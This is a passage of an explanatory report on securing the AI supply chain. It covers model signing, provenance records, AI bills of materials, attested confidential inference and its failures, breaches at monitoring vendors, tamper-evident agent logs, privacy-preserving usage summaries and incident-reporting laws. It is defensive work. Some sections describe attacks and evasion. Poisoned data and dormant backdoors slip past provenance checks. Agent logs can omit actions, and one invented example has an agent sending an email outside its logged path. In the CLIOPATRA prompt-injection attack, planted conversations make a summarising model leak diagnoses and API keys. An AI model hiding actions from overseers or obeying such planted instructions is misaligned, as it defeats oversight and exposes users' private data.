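| AI bill of materials | The author states that the system contains these parts | The author and its suppliers | A missing part, or a listed part that is itself compromised |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip started this code in a protected region | The chip maker, the code's authors and the checking software | Flaws in the code, and attacks on the chip |

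### Signing a model

A model on a hub is usually a folder of files, any of which an attacker might change. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, worked with Google and others on a common way to sign the whole folder, the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a check that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. The method has three steps:

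1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

OMS works with models of any format and size. Signing takes little time. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes less than two and a half minutes.

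The user also has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can upload a lookalike model and sign it with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Anyone who fine-tunes a signed model has to sign the result again, because the original signature no longer matches.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF says that Google's Kaggle has also integrated OMS, but does not mention Hugging Face as having done so. It warns that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train. Requesting an exact revision from Hugging Face ensures that a user gets the same files each time, but does not show who made them.

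### Recording signatures in a public log

A thief with a publisher's key could sign an altered model and send it to a single victim without the publisher knowing. Public logs make this harder. Sigstore, a signing service that OMS supports, confirms the signer's identity through an existing online account, issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a log that anyone can read. The log's operator regularly publishes a hash of the entire log. If the operator later removed or changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hashes others had saved.

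A public log of signatures gives the supply chain telemetry that no vendor can withhold. A developer can set an alert for signatures made in its name and compare them with its own list of releases. Users' software must reject any model that lacks a log entry, because otherwise an attacker with a stolen signing key could sign a model without logging it. The developer must also recognise the bad entry, which is difficult when the attacker uses the normal release system, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. The main drawback is some loss of secrecy, because competitors can see from the log that a company signed something and when.

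### Tracking how a model was built

A signature does not record what happened before signing. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean distinguishes it from a provenance record, which describes how a company built the model. SLSA, originally designed for software, is a widely used format for these records. A model's record might list the training system, the code version, the base model, the dataset and the hash of the resulting weights.

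A sceptic can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing hashes. Retraining a large model would cost about as much as the original run and, because of random variation, would usually produce different weights. Buyers therefore have to trust the record of how the model was made. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes reducing this reliance by running operations on models inside protected machines whose hardware signs evidence of what they did. The design depends on Intel's processors and Nvidia's H100 GPUs working as described, and it does not cover physical tampering with the hardware.

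Provenance records would not have kept 250 poisoned documents out of a training set, because the hash of the poisoned dataset would still be correct. The records become useful once someone discovers the poison. A data vendor that finds a bad batch can tell its customers the hash, and developers with good records can quickly look up every model trained on that batch.

Keeping such records is harder for data than for code. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that very large datasets are difficult to hash and that constantly changing ones have no obvious version number. A developer may also not know how an earlier owner filtered or edited the data.

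### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages inside a program, so a company can check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and outside services.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on AIBOMs that lists 50 elements in seven groups, including a model's hash, the earlier models it came from, the origin of its training data and the flow of data between parts of the system. The working group calls these "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson object that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum, and that companies would fill in vague entries such as "security controls" in incompatible ways. They propose starting with a shorter list. ANSSI, France's cyber agency, expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill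 of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

In July the United States and partner agencies also issued CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). This general guidance replaces a 2021 version and covers AI software and online services, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) adds that AI systems may need further elements. An ordinary SBOM is therefore the starting point for an AI product, but governments have not yet decided what to add.

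The shop that uses Fin could list Intercom's Apex model, but it has no copy of the file, so under the G7 guidance it would enter the hash as "unknown". Only Intercom could supply the hash and the name of the undisclosed open-weight model behind Apex. Friedman and Leiserson say that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these entries will often be missing for the most widely used models. They want companies to record each gap openly, which is sensible because a buyer can at least ask a supplier about a gap it knows exists.

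The accuracy and completeness of an AIBOM depend on its author's knowledge and honesty. A signature shows who wrote it but doesn't prove that it is complete. Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AIBOM describes what went into a system and doesn't show what the system is doing. An agent may connect to new tools while it works, or an intruder may replace the weights on a server, and neither would change the AIBOM.

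AIBOMs would be most useful for tracing inherited problems. For example, people using models derived from the flagged lxyuan model could have found the connection by searching a lineage entry. But someone has to run that search. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says an AIBOM is not enough by itself and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Most of the cost is staff time spent questioning suppliers and keeping the list current. Without an agreed minimum, a vendor may have to prepare a different version for each customer. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts could begin by requiring only that the vendor know what is in its product and answer questions about it. Customers could ask for this now, but they would be relying on the vendor's word.

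### Hardware attestation during inference

Signatures and inventories describe files, but an intruder can change the weights after the server has loaded them into memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by running a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a computer that the chip isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the machine's administrators. In confidential inference, the model and the customer's prompts are both inside this region.

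Remote attestation lets a customer check the region from a distance:

1. As the program starts, the chip computes a hash of its code and settings, called the measurement.
2. The customer's software sends a random number as a challenge.
3. The chip returns a signed report containing the measurement and the random number, so nobody can reuse an old report. The signature traces back to the chip maker.
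4. On a machine with Nvidia GPUs, the GPU produces a report of its own.
5. The customer's software checks the signatures, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and only then sends an encrypted prompt.

Attestation requires an expected value to compare with a machine's measurement. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production version of its Private Cloud Compute software in a public log, and its devices won't connect to a machine whose measurement isn't in the log. A provider that wanted to run a special version for one victim would have to publish that version too.

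Smaller providers such as NEAR AI and Phala have made confidential inference their main selling point. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer Cohere has added it to Model Vault, its service for businesses, and plans to release the software that runs the models so that auditors can inspect it. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said in November that it was testing confidential inference, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on designs for it.

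Few deployers can use attested inference yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four large vendors and found that none let customers of its model API use Nvidia's confidential mode. Amazon and Google offer protected machines, but neither Bedrock nor Vertex AI offered customers attested inference. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a gateway that handles about 25 trillion tokens a day.

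### What protection costs

Encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPUs takes time, but the GPUs' own calculations are almost unaffected. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one server with confidential computing on and off.

| Workload on Nvidia B200 GPUs | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
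| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Inference with standard software or an unfavourable workload | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The larger slowdowns came mostly from software that sends the GPU many small commands. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made the work 2.4 times slower. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%.

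Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low reported losses, but outside results are similar. At ETH Zurich, Chrapek and Copik measured losses of 4–8% on the older H100 (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on the H200 shrinks as inputs grow and the server handles more requests together. If a host passed on a 3% loss, the retailer with a $950 daily model bill would pay about $30 more per day. These figures exclude the time needed to start a protected machine and check its report, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure.

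Confidential computing keeps an intruder on the host from reading prompts, but it also reduces telemetry. Nvidia's profiling tools stop tracing the GPU in protected mode to avoid leaking data. The host's security team cannot read prompts to look for abuse unless the customer accepts a monitoring program inside the protected region.

### How attested systems have failed

In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI used to run its models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker could run code on one inference server and could have observed the requests it was handling on 8 November, including confidential ones. The hardware protection worked as intended, but the program it protected, which was the one NEAR AI meant to run, contained the flaw.

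NEAR AI publishes its code and settings, which gave outsiders a chance to find the problem first. According to Miller, the app maker teemoon had noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password. It missed two other flaws that the attacker needed. Miller knows of only one professional audit, in 2025, of the software these services run on.

Other failures involve things that the measurement leaves out. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe, when it audited WhatsApp's confidential AI system before launch (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one case, the system loaded a settings file after the chip had taken the measurement. An insider at WhatsApp's owner, Meta, could have used the file to run malicious code, and customers' phones would still have received a valid report. In another, the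 reports contained no random challenge, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch and partly fixed four, and the other eight were minor.

A provider may also fail to use the protection it advertises. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Miller reports that Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Attestation helps only if the customer, or a gateway acting for it, checks the report and refuses to use a machine that fails. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), a different flaw had let an attacker add a script in June to some of the protected machines that Phala's customers rented, and the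 script may have read their decrypted secrets.

Attacks on a chip are rarer and harder, but they undermine every report the chip signs. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, which requires an attacker who already controls the server's software and can briefly open the machine. A circuit board costing less than $200 makes the memory ignore updates, so the processor keeps using old encrypted data. On Intel's system, the researchers could change the stored measurement and make an attacker's machine pass as a trusted one.

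An earlier attack, TEE.fail, extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, and SecurityWeek reports that these keys could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its design was never meant to resist physical attacks.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD server chips. *TDXRay* (2026) shows how a malicious cloud operator can learn about a protected program by watching its effects on shared hardware, without decrypting its memory. Intel excludes this kind of attack from the protections it claims for its design.

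Physical attacks are a fairly remote concern for a deployer whose models run in a large cloud company's guarded data centers. They matter more when a small host rents machines from owners the deployer doesn't know. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one chip may be able to forge convincing attestation reports for a machine anywhere.

Even when the chips are sound, attestation can fail to show which server a customer is connected to. Sardar and colleagues found that an attacker could divert a connection from the genuine server the customer had checked to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. WhatsApp's system was among those affected, although Meta had already tied its reports to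 individual connections after the Trail of Bits audit.

### Proving which model answered

A customer of a closed model cannot download the weights and compare hashes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* proposes using attestation to make the comparison. The standard measurement covers the code that starts the machine, but the weights usually load afterwards, so the measured code would have to hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in the signed report. The developer could publish the hash of each version without releasing the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation in a similar way to a system that helps assess grant applications.

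Hardware attestation would be much stronger evidence than the statistical tests of model identity. A copy with a dormant backdoor might pass those tests, but its hash would differ from the published one. An investigator could also establish whether the model that answered in March was still running in June. But the customer would have to trust the chip maker's competence instead of the provider's honesty. That is probably an improvement, though everybody would still depend on one company.

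A provider can also change the product a great deal without touching the weights.

| Change | Why the weights' hash stays the same | Evidence that would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) | The model receives the prompt as text with each request | A signed hash of the full text given to the model |
| Different filter on questions or answers | The filter is a separate program, perhaps on another machine | A measurement that includes the filter |
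| Some requests sent to a cheaper model | The attested machine never receives them | A signed report tied to each answer |

Gateways add to the difficulty because they can alter a request before it reaches the attested machine. Venice, which resells confidential inference, encrypts prompts all the way to that machine. But according to Miller, a researcher known as KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answer travelled outside this protection. An insider or intruder on Venice's server could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

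*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the gateway in a protected region, so that the company operating it cannot read prompts or keys. The customer would still have to trust the gateway's code. Anyone who had accepted LiteLLM's malicious October release as the expected version would have run the malware inside the protected region, and the attestation report would still have been valid.

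*AEX* (2026) takes a less demanding approach and attaches signed statements to requests and answers as they pass between companies. The signatures would help an investigator establish which company returned or altered an answer, and would make it harder for a company to deny its part later, but they do not show which model produced the text. Hardware attestation identifies the code on a machine, but does not link that code to a particular answer unless the designers add that feature. A customer that wanted to know both which companies handled an answer and what code produced it would need signatures and attestation together.

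Providers have reasons to resist attesting everything around the model. They often revise system prompts and filters, and each revision would change the measurement and alert every customer that checks it. Many also keep their prompts secret, and a change in a secret prompt's hash shows only that the wording changed. A customer would need to see the text, or pay an auditor who can, to tell a spelling correction from an instruction to recommend a fraudulent product.

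## How can companies share monitoring data without creating a new target?

Monitoring records can help attackers as well as defenders. A company that logs everything its AI assistant reads and writes also collects customers' addresses, staff passwords and keys to other systems. This is how Cursor's agent traces came to contain working credentials. If the company sends its logs to a monitoring vendor, that vendor becomes another link in the supply chain.

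### Two breaches at monitoring companies

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to record how developers used the site where they manage their API accounts. In November 2025 hackers got into Mixpanel with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). They exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. The data included no prompts, passwords or API keys, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). In December OpenAI corrected its notice to add that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users.

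A thief could use the stolen data to write a convincing email asking a developer to "confirm" a key, though the data did not give access to any accounts. OpenAI warned users about such emails and stopped using Mixpanel. Mixpanel had detected the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (reports differ) and told OpenAI that it was investigating. Mixpanel did not share the affected dataset until 25 November, so OpenAI waited more than two weeks for the data it needed to identify whom to warn.

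Braintrust helps companies test and monitor AI products, and stores the keys they use to access model providers. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse". On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, Braintrust found that an intruder had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and probably gained access to its customers' keys. It emailed customers the next day and advised them all to replace the keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. By then, Braintrust had confirmed one affected customer, and three others had reported suspicious jumps in model usage.

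The thief at Mixpanel still had to trick someone, but the thief at Braintrust could use a stolen key immediately. A company can limit this risk by sending a monitoring vendor its traces without any keys. If the vendor has to call models itself, for example to run tests, the company can give it a separate key with a low spending limit. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Braintrust also planned to record who changed each stored key and when. Any company that holds other firms' keys needs that record.

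### Who collects, who holds and who may look

Companies can divide the work of monitoring in several ways, and each suits different attacks.

| Arrangement | Who collects and holds the records | Who may look | What it reveals best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own logs | The deployer | The deployer | Hidden instructions in documents, unexpected tool calls | A thief who uses a stolen key from another machine |
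| Gateway logs | The deployer, or the firm that runs the gateway | Whoever holds them | Calls missing from an agent's own log | Calls that bypass the gateway, or an intruder inside it |
| Provider monitoring with alerts | The model provider or inference host | The provider, which warns the customer | Stolen keys, especially when one thief uses many | Actions inside the customer's own systems |
| Shared monitoring service | An outside company, for many firms | Its analysts, and each firm for its own data | The same attacker at several firms | One break-in exposes every member |
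| Investigator access after an incident | Each company, in encrypted form | An agreed investigator, for named records | The order of events across companies | It gives no warning, and records may have expired |

A thief with a stolen API key usually sends requests directly to the provider, so they appear in the provider's logs but bypass the customer's software and gateway. The provider can also notice one network address using keys from a dozen customers, when each customer would see only a small rise in its own usage. But the provider doesn't know whether a customer has just opened an office abroad or launched a new product, so it has to ask. Its alerts need to go to a contact who checks messages even at weekends, rather than to a billing address that may go unread.

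A shared service could look for the same pattern across several providers without seeing any prompts. Members could instead send it hashes of stolen keys and suspicious network addresses. Hashing hides a long random key well, but it does not hide an address in the older, still common IPv4 format, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes. Members should therefore assume that the service, or anyone who breaks into it, can read the addresses they submit.

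Gateway logs are useful because the agent doesn't write them, so they can reveal actions missing from its own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's log lists three such emails and passes every signature check, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

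Zhao also proves a general version of this point. If all the records come from the agent and the team that runs it, and they can leave things out, a log with no violations looks the same whether none occurred or the team omitted one. No rule based only on this log can therefore reliably confirm the claim that every action followed the policy. One well-documented violation, however, is enough to disprove that claim.

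### A common format

Logs from several companies are easier to match if the fields have the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines formats for telemetry, has drafted common field names for records of model calls. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every record to name the operation and the provider, and the requested model if available. The draft recommends adding the response's identifier, the model that generated the response and the token counts.

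Software that follows the OpenTelemetry draft leaves out prompts and outputs unless the user asks for them. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the log. An engineer can then investigate a slow request without reading a customer's message, and the company can restrict the text to a few people. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, points out that one feature for recording text separately does not yet work in every programming language.

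The format is better suited to diagnosing faults than detecting theft. Its fields for a model call don't include the key or account that made the call, so a company that wants to trace a stolen key has to add its own. The recorded provider name can also be wrong, because many inference hosts accept requests written for OpenAI's interface and monitoring software may label those calls "openai". An investigator should also check the server's address. The conventions still have "Development" status, so field names may change, and a company that adopts them now should record which version it uses.

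### Removing secrets before storage

The safest time to remove a password from a trace is before the trace reaches the disk. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that removes secrets from files after they are written. As it finalises a record, it scans each file, removes any secrets it finds, then scans the cleaned file and saves the result of that second scan. But the scanner looks for known patterns, and its documentation lists passwords, login tokens, database connection strings and personal data among the things it can miss. A separate masking tool covers some of these.

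No measurement of such scanners on AI traces is available, but tests on other material suggest how much they miss. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested three tools on the same 400 sample credentials. GitHub Autopilot found all of them, Gitleaks 80% and TruffleHog 60%. According to the paper, these figures should not be used to rank the tools, because the differences are not statistically significant and partly reflect how the researchers built the samples. Gitleaks missed credentials followed by any of eight characters common in source code. NovaFabric uses a set of Gitleaks rules, so it may have the same weakness.

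*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on web applications. The best scanner overall found 77.8% of the secrets, and 86.3% of its reports were correct. If a batch of traces contained ten keys and a scanner had a 77.8% chance of catching each one independently, the chance of removing all ten would be about 8%. Scanning reduces the number of keys a thief can find, but the company should still treat the stored traces as if they contained keys.

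It is better to keep secrets out of the trace altogether. The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can add an API key after the model has written its request, so the key never appears in the text. Credentials that expire after an hour are much less useful to a thief who copies an archive months later. Monitoring tools can also leave secrets out. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on staff computers and records that an API key is present, but never its value.

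### Logs that expose tampering

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. A hash chain makes this harder because each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An intruder who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain. As with the public logs of signatures, the company can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside the company.

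Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built such a log for AI agents, described in *Agent Flight Recorder*. The log records what the agent proposed, which checks and approvals applied, what ran and what changed as a result. In tests on artificial workloads, it caught every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the hashes on a public blockchain cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that companies that already agree on an auditor may do better with a cheaper timestamping service.

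Storage and publication would be a trivial burden for the retailer with 50,000 model calls a day. With one event per call, the chain would grow by about 9 gigabytes a year and publication would cost $1.15 a day. Another system, *AuditWeave* (2026), processed about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, so it could handle a day of the retailer's events in just over a second.

It is harder to ensure that the entries were true and complete when they were written. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not guarantee that every event reaches their recorder, or that entries written after an intruder takes over are true. Zhao reports that *Hearsay* (2026) tested a hash chain over the log that an agent's own software keeps. The chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and false entries introduced for the test, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them. The same study found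 that 33 of 395 agent records would mislead a reader, because the software had dropped something the model produced or stored its own text as the model's. A company that can afford only one improvement should therefore choose a second, independent record over a hash chain.

### Short retention, with a hold after an alert

A company can delete sensitive text early and still keep a verifiable history. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions they recorded. The chain of hashes still passes its checks, and the system records the erasure as an entry.

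An alert should then stop deletion of records connected to the affected key or system. This hold has to begin with the first vague warning because the details can take weeks. With 30-day retention, OpenAI would still have had its own text from the day of the Mixpanel breach when the dataset arrived, but Fireworks' warning to Notion about customer data may have come just too late.

Investigators rarely need to read all the stored data. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each event has its own encryption key, calculated from a key for its batch. The company can release the keys to three events out of a thousand, and nobody can use them to work out the others. This protects the other events only while the company chooses what to release, because a court that ordered it to hand over the batch key could read the whole batch.

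### Summaries instead of conversations

A provider can also share patterns without sharing any conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in four main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details.
2. The software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
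3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that reveal private information.

On 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the retailer could process its 10,000 daily conversations for about $5 a day. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed.

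Most supply-chain compromises are too rare or too specific for this method. If ten requests in ten million trigger a backdoor, the rule that discards small groups will probably discard those ten. Anthropic also says it never analyses a particular customer's behaviour when it uses Clio to study usage patterns, so such a study would not show that one company's key had been stolen. The 2024 results and a 2026 pilot with outside researchers both excluded business and API customers. Clio-style summaries could still reveal a campaign that affects many accounts in a similar way.

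The summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and some symptoms, and wants to learn the diagnosis. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's, so the target's conversation completes the group. The planted conversations also contain instructions for the summarising model to include the diagnosis. When the attacker knew one symptom, the attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of test conversations, depending on the model, and its answers were almost always right. Clio's last check, a model that looks for private information, flagged none of 163 leaks.

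In a smaller test, the attack recovered API keys from 56 of 100 conversations. This result is more relevant to companies that share coding logs, but the researchers had written the conversations to ask that the key appear unchanged, which probably made it easier to extract.

Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, but showed them only the summaries. Anthropic reports in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) that privacy testers at Imperial College London had two weeks with the results and could not identify anyone. The company considers attacks using planted conversations impractical because the attacker would not know the sampling dates and most of the planted text would never enter the sample. The testers worked from finished summaries, so their audit did not test this kind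 of attack.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a very large service. If a study samples one conversation in 400, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 0.25% chance of being sampled. The argument is much weaker for a few companies that pool their logs. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the attacker five symptoms and used Claude models, the attack succeeded on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

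Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee by adding random noise so that no single conversation can change the result much. In one system that uses it, even a loose setting cut the share of correct answers from 100% to 48% for Claude models. The noise also makes the summaries less useful, and the system covers fewer topics. A small group of companies would do better to share counts and indicators of attack than summaries of what their customers wrote.

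### Contract terms

A customer usually has no right to a vendor's records unless the contract grants one. The terms below are based on the incidents, and the deadlines are suggestions rather than an industry standard.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | Export every request made with the customer's keys, with its time, network address and size, within a day of being asked | Braintrust's customers had to judge whether jumps in usage were thefts |
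| Notice deadlines | Warn the customer within 24 hours of suspecting that an intruder reached its data or keys, and supply the affected data within a week | Mixpanel took more than two weeks to supply the dataset |
| Evidence preservation | Stop deleting relevant records at the first warning, and keep a sealed copy if the customer asks for deletion | Notion deleted its data at Fireworks before it knew what the intruder had taken |
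| Narrow credentials | Accept separate keys for each task, limited by file, network address, spending and expiry date | A key to Cursor's storage opened an archive that contained other keys |
| Fast disconnection | Let the customer cut off access without the vendor's help, and rehearse this every year | An intruder reached Uber's data the day after Fireworks found misuse of its credentials |

The two notice deadlines need to be separate. If a vendor is allowed to wait until it knows exactly what the intruder took, the customer loses the days when replacing a key would do the most good. A 24-hour deadline will produce some false alarms and some notices that later prove incomplete. Replacing a key usually causes little enough disruption to make this worthwhile, but shutting down a payment system might cause too much, so the contract could require a named technical contact who can discuss the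 evidence.

Zhao recommends asking vendors which records would settle each of their claims, who writes those records, and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain them. A vendor that advertises "tamper-proof logs" should be able to name a record that its agent doesn't write.

A small company has little power to negotiate any of this with a large cloud provider, but it can still choose narrow credentials and practise disconnecting, since it mostly controls both. Vendors also depend on their own suppliers. Fireworks could not have promised records from the cloud provider behind its second breach unless its contract with that provider gave it access to them.

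### A minimum set of records for one deployer

Suppose the retailer runs its own gateway and sends its 50,000 daily calls to two model providers and one inference host, which runs an open-weight model. The retailer also shares some files with the host for testing. The table lists the minimum data it should keep. A key's number identifies the key without revealing it.

| Record | Contents | Who writes it | Keep for |
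|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Time, program, key number, server address, model requested, model that answered, provider's request number, token counts, hash of the full text | The retailer's gateway | One year |
| Provider usage | Request number, key number, time, caller's network address, token counts | Both providers and the host | One year |
| Tool calls | Time, agent, action, order number, amount, any approval | The payment and order systems | One year |
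| Administrative changes | Who created or revoked a key, changed a permission or turned off a log | The login system and gateway | One year |
| Shared files | Each file read, with key number, network address and size | The storage system | One year |
| Model version | Hash of the weights, and when the host loaded them | The host | Length of the contract |
| Full text | Instructions, documents, prompts and outputs, encrypted and stored separately | The gateway | 30 days, or longer after an alert |

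At two kilobytes per call, the gateway's call records would take up about 37 gigabytes a year, and the providers' matching records would take up about the same. A hash chain would add 9 gigabytes, and keeping 30 days of text would add 120. The total, about 200 gigabytes, would cost roughly $5 a month to store at the price used earlier. The other records are much smaller. Staff time would cost far more than storage, mostly for setting up the exports and looking into mismatches.

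Each night the retailer matches the first two records by request number. An entry in a provider's record with no match in the gateway's record means that someone used a key outside the gateway. The retailer pays about 1.9 cents per call, so a thief who spends $150 a day makes roughly 7,900 calls of ordinary size. The added spending is too small to trigger an alert set 20% above normal, but each call leaves an unmatched entry. Timeouts and repeated requests will also cause some mismatches, so the retailer needs a few weeks of normal data before it sets a threshold.

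A thief who works through the gateway leaves matching entries in both records, so the retailer would have to look for a program that calls unfamiliar models or runs at unusual hours. The retailer checks tool calls by comparing the refunds its agent reports with the refunds the payment system made. It also compares the hash the host reports with the one the model's developer published, although without hardware attestation it has to trust the host's report.

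If any check fails, the retailer revokes the key, stops deletion of the related text and sends the unmatched request numbers to the provider. A retailer that cannot set all this up at once should start with the first two records. Matching them requires no customer text and can expose a stolen key on the first night after a thief uses it.

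## Which laws and institutions make companies report or share what they see?

A retailer that finds a stolen key by matching its records usually has no legal duty to tell anyone, and the host that lost the key may have none either. Most reporting laws apply only to certain kinds of companies, and many apply only after someone has been harmed.

The table compares seven duties as they stood in early December 2026. NIS2 is the European Union's general cybersecurity directive, and DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is its equivalent for finance. The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

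| Duty | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | How fast | Does a supplier's compromise count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | National authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Only if it leads to one of these harms |
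| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious security breaches | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | Only if it involves the developer's model |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors, including cloud services | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage | National response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report in a month | Yes, if it seriously affects the firm's own service |
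| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major IT incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after judging it major, and within 24 of discovery | Yes, if it affects a critical service |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California's | Office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Rarely |
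| SEC rule on cyber incidents | Listed companies | A cyber incident that matters to investors | The public | 4 business days after deciding that it matters | Yes, if it matters to the listed company's investors |

### An EU duty with almost nothing to apply to

High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of some products. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must investigate a serious incident. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could prevent a company from restarting a server and erasing evidence of altered weights held in memory.

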